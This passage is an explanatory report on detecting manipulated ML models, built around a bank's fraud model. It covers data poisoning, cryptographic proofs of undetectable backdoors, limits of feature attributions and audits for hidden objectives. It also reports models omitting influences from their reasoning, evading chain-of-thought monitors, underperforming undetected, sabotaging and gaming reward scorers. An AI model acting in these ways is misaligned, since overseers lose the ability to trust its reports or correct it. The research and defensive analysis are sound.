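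This works because the attacker changed existing data. The bank can protect itself in the same way by storing a hash of each day's payments and checking it before training, which would expose any later edit to a record or label.

Provenance is less decisive when the attacker creates the data herself. The fraudster's 300 payments were real and the bank recorded them accurately, so the history of each record is complete and contains no unauthorised change. The payments are poison because of her reason for sending them, which the bank's records don't include.

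Someone else can also take control of an item's source without changing how the source is listed. Han and colleagues describe work by Carlini and colleagues on LAION-400M, a collection that lists the web addresses of images. Some of the addresses were on expired domains. An attacker who bought these domains could have controlled 0.01% of the collection, or about 40,000 of its 400 million images. The list would still have shown the original sources. Checking each image against a hash from the day it was listed would have revealed any later replacement, but not an image that was poisoned before then. Souly and colleagues mention a similar weakness in data from outside contractors, since an attacker could get a job with one.

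In the tennis ball example, nobody tampered with the training data, so there is no tampering to find. The model still has a weakness, and an attacker can exploit it to manipulate the output by changing the model's inputs.

Provenance still gives the analyst evidence that the content lacks. Suppose the 300 payments went to 40 supplier accounts, and 38 of these were opened in the same fortnight. If one in 1,000 of the natural rare kinds has such a narrow origin, about 17 of the 16,700 will match by chance. The trigger is then one of 18 candidates instead of one of 16,701. This calculation assumes that a trigger exists, and a patient fraudster could avoid the match by opening her accounts over a year.

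Eighteen patterns are few enough to investigate by hand. The analyst can ask the senders which accounting program they use, then ask its maker whether the program writes references in this format. If the maker confirms it, the harmless explanation becomes much more likely, although a fraudster can buy the same program.

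## Proofs that some backdoors cannot be detected

The fraudster with her 300 payments could influence only the bank's training data. If the bank hires another firm to train its model, that firm controls the whole procedure. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that such a firm can install backdoors that no practical test of the model will find.

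Their example is a bank that hires a company called Snoogle to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The model sees each applicant's name, age, income and address and the amount requested. It does well when the bank tests it on a small held-out set of applications. But Snoogle has kept a secret key that lets it slightly alter any application so that the model approves it. Snoogle sells this as a "profile-cleaning" service, and might tell a customer who wants €20,000 to ask for €20,013.37.

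The spot check misses the backdoor because altered applications are too rare to turn up in a random sample. A careful bank would run other tests too, and might demand the model's weights. Whether these steps can reveal the backdoor depends on the type of model and on what the bank can see.

### Telling two sources apart in a limited time

The proofs rely on computational indistinguishability, a concept from cryptography that can be defined with a game. A referee secretly picks one of two sources, draws an item from it and hands the item to a tester, who has to guess the source. Her advantage is the difference between how often she answers "the first" when the item comes from the first source and how often she gives that answer when it comes from the second. The two sources are computationally indistinguishable if every tester who works in a reasonable time has a negligible advantage.

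A pseudorandom number generator shows why the time limit matters. It stretches a short secret number, say 128 bits long, into a million bits that look like coin tosses. It can produce at most 2^128 of the 2^1,000,000 possible sequences, so the total variation distance between its output and real coin tosses is almost 1. A tester with unlimited time could try every secret number and nearly always tell the two apart, but at a billion billion attempts per second this would take about 11 trillion years.

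Cryptographers define "reasonable" and "negligible" in terms of a security parameter *n*, roughly the length of the secret. The tester's running time may grow no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as n³. As *n* grows, her advantage must eventually fall below 1 divided by any fixed power of *n*, even 1/n¹⁰⁰.

Nobody has proved that any problem is hard in the way these definitions require. Cryptographers therefore assume that certain well-studied problems are hard, and prove that anyone who could tell the two sources apart could also solve one of those problems.

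### The definition of an undetectable backdoor

Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor relative to an honest training procedure, which takes data and returns a model. The backdoor consists of two programs. The first takes the same data and returns a model and a secret key. The second uses the key to alter any input slightly so that the model's output changes to the opposite one. The backdoor is undetectable if the models from the first program are computationally indistinguishable from honestly trained ones.

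The definition has a black-box and a white-box version, depending on the tester's access to the model. In a third, weaker version, she learns only averages such as the model's accuracy, which is about all the bank can learn from a held-out test.

An undetectable backdoor can't noticeably reduce the model's accuracy, because the tester could then detect it by measuring accuracy. For the same reason, altered inputs must almost never occur by accident.

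### Which models the proofs cover

Goldwasser and colleagues give three proofs that some backdoors cannot be detected. Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) give a fourth in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*.

| Result | Training procedures covered | Tester's access | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, any model | All | Black-box | One-way functions exist |
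| Goldwasser and colleagues, random Fourier features | Networks with one random hidden layer of cosine units | White-box | Certain lattice problems are hard, even for quantum computers |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random ReLU features | Networks with one random hidden layer of a simpler kind of unit | White-box | Planted cliques are hard to find |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | All, if obfuscation follows | White-box | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist |

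A one-way function is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. For example, multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the product. The lattice problems involve finding short distances in a regular grid of points with many dimensions. A planted clique is a group of people who all know one another, hidden in a large random network of acquaintances.

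The first result applies to every model, but it guarantees that the backdoor is undetectable only to testers who can query the model without reading it. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can read the model may be able to detect the backdoor. The result therefore matters most to a bank that rents its model and can only query it.

This backdoor is also non-replicable, meaning that seeing many altered inputs doesn't help someone who lacks the key make a new one. That would defeat the analyst's test of copying the odd reference format into other payments, because each alteration works only on the payment the attacker made it for.

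In the second and third results, Snoogle can follow the agreed procedure exactly, on the agreed data, and tamper only with the random numbers used in training. Even if it then hands over the weights, the data and the random numbers, no efficient test will reveal the backdoor. The random Fourier version is easy to copy, because anyone who sees a single application before and after the alteration can work out how to alter any other. The ReLU version changes answers in only one direction, which is enough for a firm that sells loan approvals.

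The proof by Kalavasis and colleagues covers any training procedure, provided that the firm obfuscates the model afterwards. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but is very hard to understand. A firm might do this for honest reasons, such as protecting trade secrets or personal data. The researchers call their constructions "purely theoretical", and a bank could refuse to buy an obfuscated model.

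According to Goldwasser and colleagues, the input also has to be longer than the security parameter in practice. A photograph is easily long enough, but a payment record with a few dozen fields may not be.

### A backdoor hidden even from unlimited computing power

All four results leave open the possibility that a tester with enough time would find the backdoor. In their ICML paper *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) prove that, for one class of networks, the honest and backdoored models are close in total variation distance. This limits how well any detector can tell them apart, even one with unlimited time and knowledge of all the weights.

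The theorem covers networks of any depth that meet three conditions. The first layer must compress the input with random weights that stay fixed during training. The later layers must roughly preserve the distances between the inputs they receive. The network's inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

If the first layer compresses *n* numbers to *m*, the total variation distance is at most about √(m/n), apart from constant and logarithmic factors. Ignoring those factors, the distance is at most about 0.1 when the layer compresses 10,000 numbers to 100. A test with 5% false alarms could then catch at most 15% of the backdoored models. Cryptographers would not call this advantage negligible, and Bogdanov and colleagues show that a fast test can achieve an advantage about this large. Their guarantee therefore leaves the tester a small advantage,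 though it holds however much time she has. The computational guarantee reduces that advantage to almost nothing, but only if her time is limited.

With the key of Bogdanov and colleagues, two distant inputs receive unusually close outputs, whereas with Snoogle's key a small change to the input causes a large change in the output. This matters for networks that produce embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place similar inputs close together. Suppose the bank trusts a payment if its embedding is close to that of one of the customer's past payments. For each past payment, the trainer could find a payment that differs from it in every field but has almost the same embedding.

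But she can't choose what that second payment looks like, so it may be useless for theft. The distance is a total over the whole input, and in the proof each number changes by only one step, such as one shade of grey.

Honestly trained networks of this kind contain such pairs too, but the dishonest trainer knows how to find them. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the key can efficiently find even one pair that is nearly as close.

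Bogdanov and colleagues criticise the 2022 paper for not checking whether outsiders could do as well without the key. For the paper's random Fourier backdoor, outsiders can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. The backdoor may be perfectly hidden, but it gives the key holder no power that others lack.

Bogdanov and colleagues tried their method on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small grey pictures of clothing. A classifier that used their network's embeddings labelled about 89% of the test pictures correctly, while purely linear models reached at most about 84%, so networks that meet the conditions can still learn something useful. They also used the key to alter a picture of an ankle boot, and the altered picture's embedding was much closer to the original's than another ankle boot's was. But the first layer compressed 784 pixels to 256 numbers, which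 makes √(m/n) about 0.57, so the theorem guarantees little secrecy at this size. They leave the exact distance to future work.

Bogdanov and colleagues also tested single layers that compressed 100 numbers to between 10 and 30. With the key, they could bring two outputs hundreds of millions of times closer together than any of three search algorithms could. The statistical guarantee no longer holds for backdoors this strong. They think it is plausible that such backdoors are still computationally undetectable, but they have not proved it.

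They used embeddings because their second condition excludes most classifiers, which have to compress many numbers into a few answers. It also excludes the bank's fraud model, which gives each payment a single score. Many payments already share a score, so knowing another pair with the same score would give nobody special power.

### From some backdoors to all manipulation

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible". They show that no practical test catches every backdoor, but tests can still catch some. For example, the scanner using EX-RAY found most of the backdoored models in one evaluation.

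The attacker in the proofs is a malicious trainer. The fraudster who sends payments to the bank can't choose the random numbers used in training or rewrite the finished model, so she has to poison the data. Goldwasser and colleagues think poisoning would probably not meet their definition of undetectable, because existing defences can find the traces it leaves in a model's internal representations.

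The white-box proofs also do not cover most networks in ordinary use. Developers usually start with random weights but then train every layer, which is why Goldwasser and colleagues call their random-feature backdoors a proof of concept. Later work is closer to practice. Bogdanov and colleagues report that *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan et al., 2026) proves a computational result for already-trained image classifiers.

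More importantly for the analyst, the theorems concern models rather than individual outputs. The tester in the definition receives a model and tries to decide how it was made. She isn't given an altered application and can't make one without the key. A bank that uses the model, however, will receive altered applications once Snoogle has customers for them.

Choi and Wu point out that comparing such an input with its close neighbours can expose it (*Backdoors in ML Models*, 2026, lecture notes from an MIT course taught by one of Goldwasser's co-authors). Nearly all of those neighbours lack the exact alteration, so the model treats them normally. If the model approves a loan of €20,013.37 but refuses the same applicant at €20,013.36, €20,013.38 and hundreds of other nearby amounts, the bank has good reason to investigate. The analyst made a similar check when she rewrote the payment reference.

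This check requires the bank to decide in advance how far from the input to look, and Choi and Wu warn that an attacker can design a backdoor to evade any fixed distance. An isolated approval shows that the output is unreliable but doesn't prove who caused it, because it could also be an ordinary adversarial example in an honestly trained model.

The tester in the proofs also sees only the model and its training. A real bank can notice that borrowers with oddly precise loan amounts keep defaulting, or hear about the profile-cleaning service from a customer. If Snoogle used the random Fourier version, one customer who kept both the original and altered versions of his application could give the bank enough information to recognise the other altered applications.

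Even proof that someone had planted a key wouldn't prove bad intent. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that an honest trainer could use such a key to show that a model is hers.

The proofs rule out a general way to certify that a model has no backdoor by examining the finished model. Suppose an ideal training procedure produced models with no adversarial examples. If Snoogle could plant an undetectable backdoor in one of these models, every input would have an adversarial example, but no efficient test could distinguish the backdoored model from a robust one. So if the bank has reason to distrust whoever trained a model, a clean scan can't justify trusting the model.

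### Disarming a backdoor without finding it

Because they consider detection hopeless in general, Goldwasser and colleagues look at ways to make a backdoor harmless without knowing whether it exists.

The bank could require a cryptographic proof that Snoogle ran the agreed training procedure on the agreed data. The white-box results show that the proof must also cover the random numbers. The bank could supply these, Snoogle could prove that it drew them properly, or several servers could generate them together, which works if at least one is honest. Producing such proofs takes considerably more work than the training. A more serious limit, according to Goldwasser and colleagues, is that verification works only when Snoogle provides only computing power. If the bank also relies on Snoogle's expertise to design the training, there is no agreed procedure to check. Verification also doesn't help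 a bank that downloads a finished model.

The bank could also train the model further after delivery to try to break the backdoor by changing the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this can fail completely, because anyone can convert a neural network into another of similar size that gives the same answers but that gradient descent, the usual training method, can't change. The bank would probably notice that its training had no effect. But Goldwasser and colleagues also argue that most natural versions of their any-model backdoor survive further training, and in those versions the rest of the network can still learn. They leave open whether their white-box backdoors would survive.

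Randomised evaluation works on the inputs instead. The bank adds random noise to each input many times, runs the model on every noisy copy and averages the scores. A small alteration then has little effect, because the noise drowns it out. For scores between −1 and 1 and noise with standard deviation σ, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that two inputs *x* and *x′* satisfy:

difference in average score ≤ (e√2 / σ) × distance between x and x′

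Since e√2 is about 3.84, noise 40 times as large as the alteration keeps the difference below 0.1. This holds for any model, even a maliciously built one. By a standard formula, about 740 queries per payment bring the estimated average within 0.1 of the exact one 95% of the time. The bank's 100,000 payments would therefore require 74 million queries a day.

To choose how much noise to add, the bank has to know roughly how large the alteration could be. If the attacker knows the noise level, she can plant a backdoor that uses larger alterations or a different kind. More noise also makes the model less accurate, and in the extreme case, the amount needed to stop the backdoor from working would make the model useless on unaltered inputs.

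The loss of accuracy may be greatest for legitimate unusual outputs. Goldwasser and colleagues can limit this loss only by assuming that the right answer changes gradually between inputs. But a model that rightly relies on a small detail, such as the letter that marks a salary payment, would lose much of the benefit of that detail if noise kept changing it. Averaging also does nothing against the backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues, because it tends to bring outputs closer together.

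Choi and Wu describe a less demanding defence against the any-model backdoor. Before running the model, the bank replaces the part of the input that the backdoor reads with random values, which disables the backdoor even if nobody ever finds it. But the bank has to know which part to replace, and the model must be able to work without the information in that part.

Kalavasis and colleagues maintain that they could modify their backdoors to withstand the defences proposed against them. Bogdanov and colleagues also cite experiments by Eggen, Reiestad and co-authors (*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, 2026) in which backdoors in modern classifiers survived several defences applied after training.

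## What an explanation can show about manipulation

Even if the bank can't certify its fraud model, it can use software to explain individual scores. Suppose the software reports that the €480,000 payment scored low because the customer is a construction firm and the supplier sells cranes. The analyst finds this convincing, but it may not be enough to conclude that nobody has tampered with the output.

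That conclusion needs three premises. The explanation has to reflect the computation that produced the score, tampering has to change the explanation, and the analyst has to know what an explanation of a legitimate output looks like in order to recognise the change.

The explanation comes from a separate program that summarises the fraud model, so it may not reflect how the model computed the score. Perhaps the odd reference format lowered the score and the cranes contributed almost nothing.

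Even an accurate explanation can miss tampering. If a thief edits a supplier's record so that a three-week-old account appears to be three years old, the explanation software will correctly report that the model rates long-established suppliers as lower risk. Poisoning can also work through ordinary features. A fraudster who sends hundreds of small, honest payments to newly registered crane dealers may train the model to rate crane dealers as lower risk. "The supplier sells cranes" is then an accurate and sensible-sounding explanation for the score, even though the fraudster created the association between cranes and low risk.

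A genuine discovery can have a strange explanation. Suppose builders in this city pay €85 for a permit to put a crane on a public road, and the model has learned that large payments to crane suppliers often follow. When the software reports that the score is low because the customer paid the city council €85 nine days earlier, the payment looks like a trigger to the analyst.

The plausibility of an explanation is still evidence about whether an output was manipulated if manipulated outputs get plausible explanations less often than legitimate ones do. Suppose 95% of legitimate outputs and 60% of manipulated ones get an explanation the analyst finds plausible. If 1 in 10,000 outputs is manipulated, a plausible explanation lowers the chance of manipulation to about 1 in 16,000, and an implausible one raises it to about 1 in 1,250. Nobody knows the real percentages for a bank, but researchers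 have tested parts of the argument.

### How a feature attribution works

A feature attribution divides a model's output among the features of the input. SHAP, one of the most common methods, compares the input with one or more others, called the baseline. It replaces the baseline's features with the input's, one at a time, and records how much the output changes at each step. Because the order can affect these changes, SHAP averages each feature's change over all possible orders.

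In a simplified example, only the amount and the reference format vary. The baseline is an ordinary €200 payment.

| Payment | Ordinary reference | Odd reference |
|---|---|---|
| €200 | 10 | 8 |
| €480,000 | 84 | 22 |

If SHAP changes the amount first, the score rises by 74 (from 10 to 84), and the odd reference then lowers it by 62. If it changes the reference first, the score falls by 2, and the amount then raises it by 14. The averages are +44 for the amount and −32 for the reference. They add up to 12, the difference between the payment's score of 22 and the baseline's score of 10.

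This explanation shows that the reference matters but understates how much. Rewriting this payment's reference would raise its score by 62, not 32. The result also depends on the baseline. If the software compares the payment with a €200 payment that also has the odd format, the amount gets +14 and the reference gets 0. The explanation then no longer shows the trigger, although the model is the same and SHAP's arithmetic is correct.

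### What attributions can't guarantee

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this weakness is general. Their theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, in a model that adds up a separate effect for each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's effect. SHAP has both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, another common method, which adds up the model's sensitivity to each feature along a path from the baseline to the input.

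If a model has only one feature, completeness alone requires that feature's attribution to equal the score minus the average baseline score. A payment whose score equals that average therefore gets an attribution of 0, even if a tiny change to the feature would move the score to 90.

The theorem concerns a user who sees only the attribution and has to decide which of two ways the model behaves near a given input. For example, she may want to know whether changing a feature slightly would change the score. Bilodeau and colleagues measure her success by how well she does on the least favourable models, and prove that:

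hit rate ≤ false-alarm rate

She could do as well by guessing. The proof requires a baseline that extends beyond the neighbourhood she asks about and a type of model flexible enough to vary there, as most neural networks are. One can then leave the model unchanged near the payment and adjust it elsewhere until the feature gets any attribution one likes.

A guarantee that covers even the least favourable model is demanding, and ordinary training might rarely produce such models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They tested whether attributions could show which features the output was sensitive to, and whether raising a feature would raise the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost all the experiments. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near an input sometimes did much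 better on tables, but not on images.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that even for very simple functions, one group of correlated features is enough to make standard attributions fail. It proposes attributing the output to groups of features instead. In the bank's data, the odd format and newly opened accounts occur together, so a group containing both may be more informative than either feature alone.

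Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model directly instead of summarising it. In one of their examples, about 20,000 queries are enough to tell whether any of ten features matters, with no false alarms and a hit rate above 90%. But the number of queries needed depends on how abruptly the output can change, and a backdoor can change it very abruptly. If the trigger is an amount ending in 37 cents, queries at multiples of €100 will miss it.

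When the analyst rewrote the payment reference, she needed only one such query because she already suspected the format. Attributions could help her choose what to query, as long as she doesn't rule out a feature because its attribution is low.

### Searching for an unknown signal

An investigator often starts without a suspicion. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations help in such cases. They planted signals in training images, as someone poisoning the data might. In one set of hand X-rays, every image of a child before puberty carried a hospital's tag. Other signals were a striped pattern and a blurred background. The researchers counted a model as defective if adding the signal to other images made it predict the associated class more than 85% of the time, and as normal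 if this happened less than 10% of the time for every signal.

The tests covered three kinds of explanation. Feature attributions highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered to the model's answer. Concept methods measure how much an idea that the user names, such as "striped", affects the answer. Training-point rankings list the training images that most influenced the answer.

When the researchers gave a defective model a tagged image, the attributions highlighted the tag, but they also tended to highlight it for models that didn't rely on it. The team scored how closely each attribution matched one that highlighted only the tag, with 1 as a perfect match. On photographs of dogs, the simplest attribution method averaged 0.71 for models that relied on the tag and 0.76 for models that didn't. Concept methods raised fewer false alarms, but the user had to name the right concept, and even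 then the methods did poorly on the blur.

None of the methods conclusively revealed a defective model when there was no tagged image to inspect. The analyst is better off because she can inspect the suspicious payment, which has the odd format. An explanation is therefore more likely to help her after an attack than before one.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, how strongly they would recommend various dog-breed classifiers, from 1 to 5. Among participants who didn't know about the planted signals, the median rating for defective models was 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation. The explanations made people more doubtful, but not enough to reject the models. One kind, the training-point ranking, also lowered the median rating for normal models to 3. The median for defective models fell to 2 only among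 people who knew about the signals and had concept explanations.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this, arguing that some explanations may be effective against unknown signals. Both papers could be right if the explanations contain the relevant information but people overlook it. Adebayo and colleagues doubted whether their findings would carry over from images to other data. More recent research has concentrated on language models, which can produce written explanations of their own outputs.

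### Reasoning that a language model writes down

Suppose the bank has a language model review each held payment and recommend whether to release it. Modern language models often write out intermediate steps, called the chain of thought, before they answer. The bank could store this text and read it whenever a recommendation looks odd.

Such reasoning is faithful if it mentions what influenced the answer. To test this, researchers ask a model the same multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer A. If the model switches to A when given the hint, the hint presumably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions it.

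Chen and colleagues at the AI developer Anthropic ran such a test in 2025. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet's explanations included the hints that had influenced its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. The unfaithful explanations were longer than the faithful ones, so detail is not evidence that an explanation is complete. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, less than 2% of their explanations mentioned it. Written reasoning would have been most useful in that case, because it resembles gaming the score.

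Young repeated the test on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions and six types of hint. The share of hints acknowledged ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and a model's family and training predicted its share better than its size did. These figures depend partly on how one judges whether a text acknowledges a hint. Young found that three automated methods, applied to the same cases, gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, which is too small a difference to explain the whole range between models.

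A bank that stored only a model's final answers would miss most of the evidence of what influenced them. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced one of 12 such models. In 55.4% of them, the chain of thought mentioned the hint but the answer shown to the user did not. In 11.8%, neither mentioned it.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to this test, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. *Thought Branches* (2025) raises the possibility that a hint acts as a subtle bias that builds up over many steps. In that case, each step may be a real part of the computation even though the text omits what biased it. The omission is still a problem for an analyst looking for manipulation, because she wants to know about the bias.

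METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) makes a stronger objection, which is that the usual hints are so easy that a model can use them without writing anything down. METR gave models difficult mathematics problems with clues of varying difficulty, some of which the models could decipher only by working through them in writing. In 21,272 runs with these harder clues, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue. Dhoot, in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, reports a similar pattern across 11 models from six families.

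If this holds generally, a model that planned a complicated theft would probably leave traces of the plan in its written reasoning. But a model can recognize a simple trigger without working through any steps, so if a backdoored model clears every payment with the odd reference format, the format need not appear in its written reasoning.

METR also built a detector that read the reasoning and judged whether the model had used a clue. It caught 99.3% of such runs, and nearly as many when the clue was easy, but wrongly flagged 3.8% of honest runs. These results may not transfer to payments, because a model that copies the answer to a hard problem has to fake or omit a derivation, while it can easily write a few sensible sentences in favour of paying a crane supplier. A false-alarm rate of 3.8% would also be far too high for a bank where manipulation is rare.

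These tests are becoming harder to run. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* quotes an Anthropic report that Claude Opus 4 used such clues much less often than earlier models, which made the company's assessments less informative. A model that ignores a hint is harder to manipulate this way, but researchers learn little about what it would disclose if something did influence it.

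The reasoning of newer models may also reveal less. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that a monitor can learn less from its reasoning. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the accompanying technical report as calling the decrease "substantial". Astra is better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information. In tests that pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed.

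OpenAI notes that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade the monitors, and that in its other evaluations Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in innocent-looking text, and infers that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. That would fit METR's results. But clearing a payment when a trigger appears also needs little reasoning, so this limit would do little to protect the bank.

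### Auditors searching for a hidden objective

Investigators can check a model's explanation by questioning the model, inspecting its internal signals and searching its training data. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested how well these methods work. They trained a language model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers and to conceal that objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what the objective was.

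*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) notes that three of the four teams found it. Those three had access to the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only query the model. This suggests that access matters, but only one team had restricted access, and its failure could also reflect its skill or luck. The exercise also doesn't show which kind of access helped, since the successful teams had both.

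Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, so Anthropic had AI agents play it many times. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts and tended to fixate on its early ideas. When many agents worked in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Tools for reading the model's internal signals and for searching its training data were both key to winning. The agents may succeed less often in other cases, because Anthropic developed them on this same game.

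Testing tools on one model with one hidden objective supports only narrow conclusions about them. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses matched the behaviour.

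| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation, plus a helper model that writes many varied texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Conversation, plus a tool that adjusts the target's internal signals towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tool needed only the ability to query the model. It worked mainly on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and such models tend to reproduce those descriptions, so its success need not contradict the human exercise. On the most resistant models, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points, and the average success rate was 22.2%. Tools that read or changed internal signals helped the agent on some models but made it slightly worse on the more resistant ones.

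Part of the difficulty was interpretation. One model secretly wrote programs that contained the expected test answers instead of solving the problem. A tool that translates internal signals into readable descriptions found signals about the input and output formats of programming contests. This explanation reflected the model's computation and contained a sign of the tampering, but the agents didn't recognise the sign and failed to guess the behaviour. The honesty tool caused the opposite error. It often made models report faults they didn't have, which misled the agents.

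All 56 models had a planted behaviour, and the agent's instructions were to find it. The benchmark therefore measures how often an investigator identifies a manipulation she knows is there. The analyst doesn't know whether there is one, and the success rates don't show how often an agent would report a manipulation in an untouched model. The behaviours were also narrow additions to a finished model, which may make them easier to find than ones that develop gradually during training.

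*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes narrowing the search by comparing a retrained model with the one it came from. One of its methods isolates the strongest pattern in the differences between the two models' weights. The bank could compare its fraud model with last month's version, but if it trains each version from scratch, the weights will differ everywhere. Researchers have also tried to flag unusual internal processing automatically, without interpreting it.

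### Models that people can read

A different response is to avoid models that need a separate explanation. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that trying to explain black boxes perpetuates bad practice, and that organisations should design interpretable models instead. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) argues that using a black box needs to be justified. It questions whether high-stakes decisions ever require one, and notes that most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable model.

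The bank could replace its fraud model with a scorecard. Every payment starts with 10 points. The scorecard adds 50 if the amount is above €100,000 and 24 if the supplier's account is less than a month old. The training procedure chooses these numbers from the data. If the data include the fraudster's 300 payments, the procedure may also add a line that subtracts 62 points for the odd reference format. The €480,000 payment then scores 10 + 50 + 24 − 62 = 22, and the bank clears it.

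A scorecard's explanation is its computation, so the premise that failed for SHAP holds automatically. The poisoning is also visible as a line in the scorecard, which anyone can read without guessing a trigger or querying the model.

A scorecard may be less accurate than a network, because a few dozen separate lines can't express everything that millions of weights can. The difference is likely to be larger for photographs or free text than for tables, though Rudin includes an example from computer vision to show that interpretable models are possible there too. The bank can use its held-out test set to measure how much accuracy it would lose, although an average score could hide losses on rare kinds of payment.

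Those rare kinds also make it hard to keep the model readable. If the bank's data contain 16,700 of them and the scorecard has a clear line for each, an analyst spending a minute on each line would need seven working weeks to read them all, and the bank would have trained the next version by then. A shorter scorecard is readable because it leaves out most of the rare kinds, including some of the discoveries the bank wanted a learned model to make.

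Interpretability doesn't make the training data trustworthy either. The analyst can read the line for the odd format, but she still has to find out whether a fraudster planted it. A poisoner can also avoid adding a strange line. If the poisoner's payments cause the training procedure to penalise supplier accounts under two weeks old instead of under a month, the scorecard contains only a slightly different number, and the poisoner's three-week-old account avoids the 24-point penalty.

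A readable model makes it easier to act on a suspicion. The bank can delete the line for the odd format and list every past payment whose verdict would change. If most of them are builders' honest purchases, the bank will know that the deletion would mostly hurt honest customers.

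## Detecting unusual processing inside the model

Suppose the analyst has 2,500 past payments on which she believes the fraud model worked as intended. She can't follow the model's calculations for these or for the €480,000 payment, but software can measure how similar the calculations are. If the calculations for the €480,000 payment differ sharply from the rest, the model may have cleared it for a reason that played no part in its other decisions.

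Mechanistic anomaly detection flags outputs that a model produced by unusual internal processing, whatever the outputs look like. A trusted set of examples, on which people believe the model works as intended, defines what counts as normal. The detector doesn't have to produce a human-readable explanation. Paul Christiano and Mark Xu described the idea in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, an informal research note from the Alignment Research Center (ARC).

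### The diamond in the vault

ARC imagines a diamond in a vault, several cameras, and a model that predicts what the cameras will show over the next hour. The model predicts that the diamond will stay in view. It may predict this because the diamond will still be there, or because a thief will tamper with the cameras or leave a fake, and the predicted pictures look the same in each case. ARC proposes collecting cases in which the diamond appeared on camera and really was there, and finding the mechanism inside the model that normally produces this prediction. The next step is to check whether the same mechanism accounts for a new prediction.

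Searching for unusual processing differs from searching for unusual inputs because, as ARC points out, a model may process an outlier normally and an innocuous input abnormally. For example, the fraud model may clear a rare payment for a crane with the same calculations it uses for diggers, but clear a €180 theft only because of the trigger. A detector that picked up this difference would pass the crane payment and stop the theft, whereas a check for rare payments would do the reverse.

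But a legitimate output can also come from a new mechanism. Suppose nobody tried to rob the vault in any of the trusted cases, and an AI system now devises a clever way to stop a robber. The diamond stays safe for a reason that never occurred in the trusted cases. ARC warns that the detector may "work too well" and flag this defence just as it would flag a tampered camera.

A second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond, might help. Whether no thief came or the defence worked, the camera and the plate both give normal readings because the diamond is safe. A thief has to fake each reading separately, so the faked readings lack that common cause. ARC thought a detector might be able to use this difference but put the idea aside because it hadn't yet adequately defined what it means to explain a model's behaviour.

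### Distance from the trusted average

A much simpler detector does without explanations and compares the model's activations, the internal signals a network computes between receiving an input and giving an answer. The bank runs the model on every trusted payment and records the activations at one stage of the calculation. It computes their average, *μ*, and their covariance matrix, *Σ*, which records how much each signal varies and which signals rise and fall together. For a new payment with activations *a*, the detector then computes the Mahalanobis distance:

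d(a) = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

The bank flags the payment if this distance exceeds a threshold.

Multiplying by Σ⁻¹, the inverse of the covariance matrix, gives more weight to deviations that break the usual pattern. Take two signals with an average of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. A payment that puts both signals at 2 has a distance of about 2.1. A payment that puts one at 1 and the other at −1 has a distance of about 4.5, even though each signal is closer to its average, because the signals rarely move in opposite directions.

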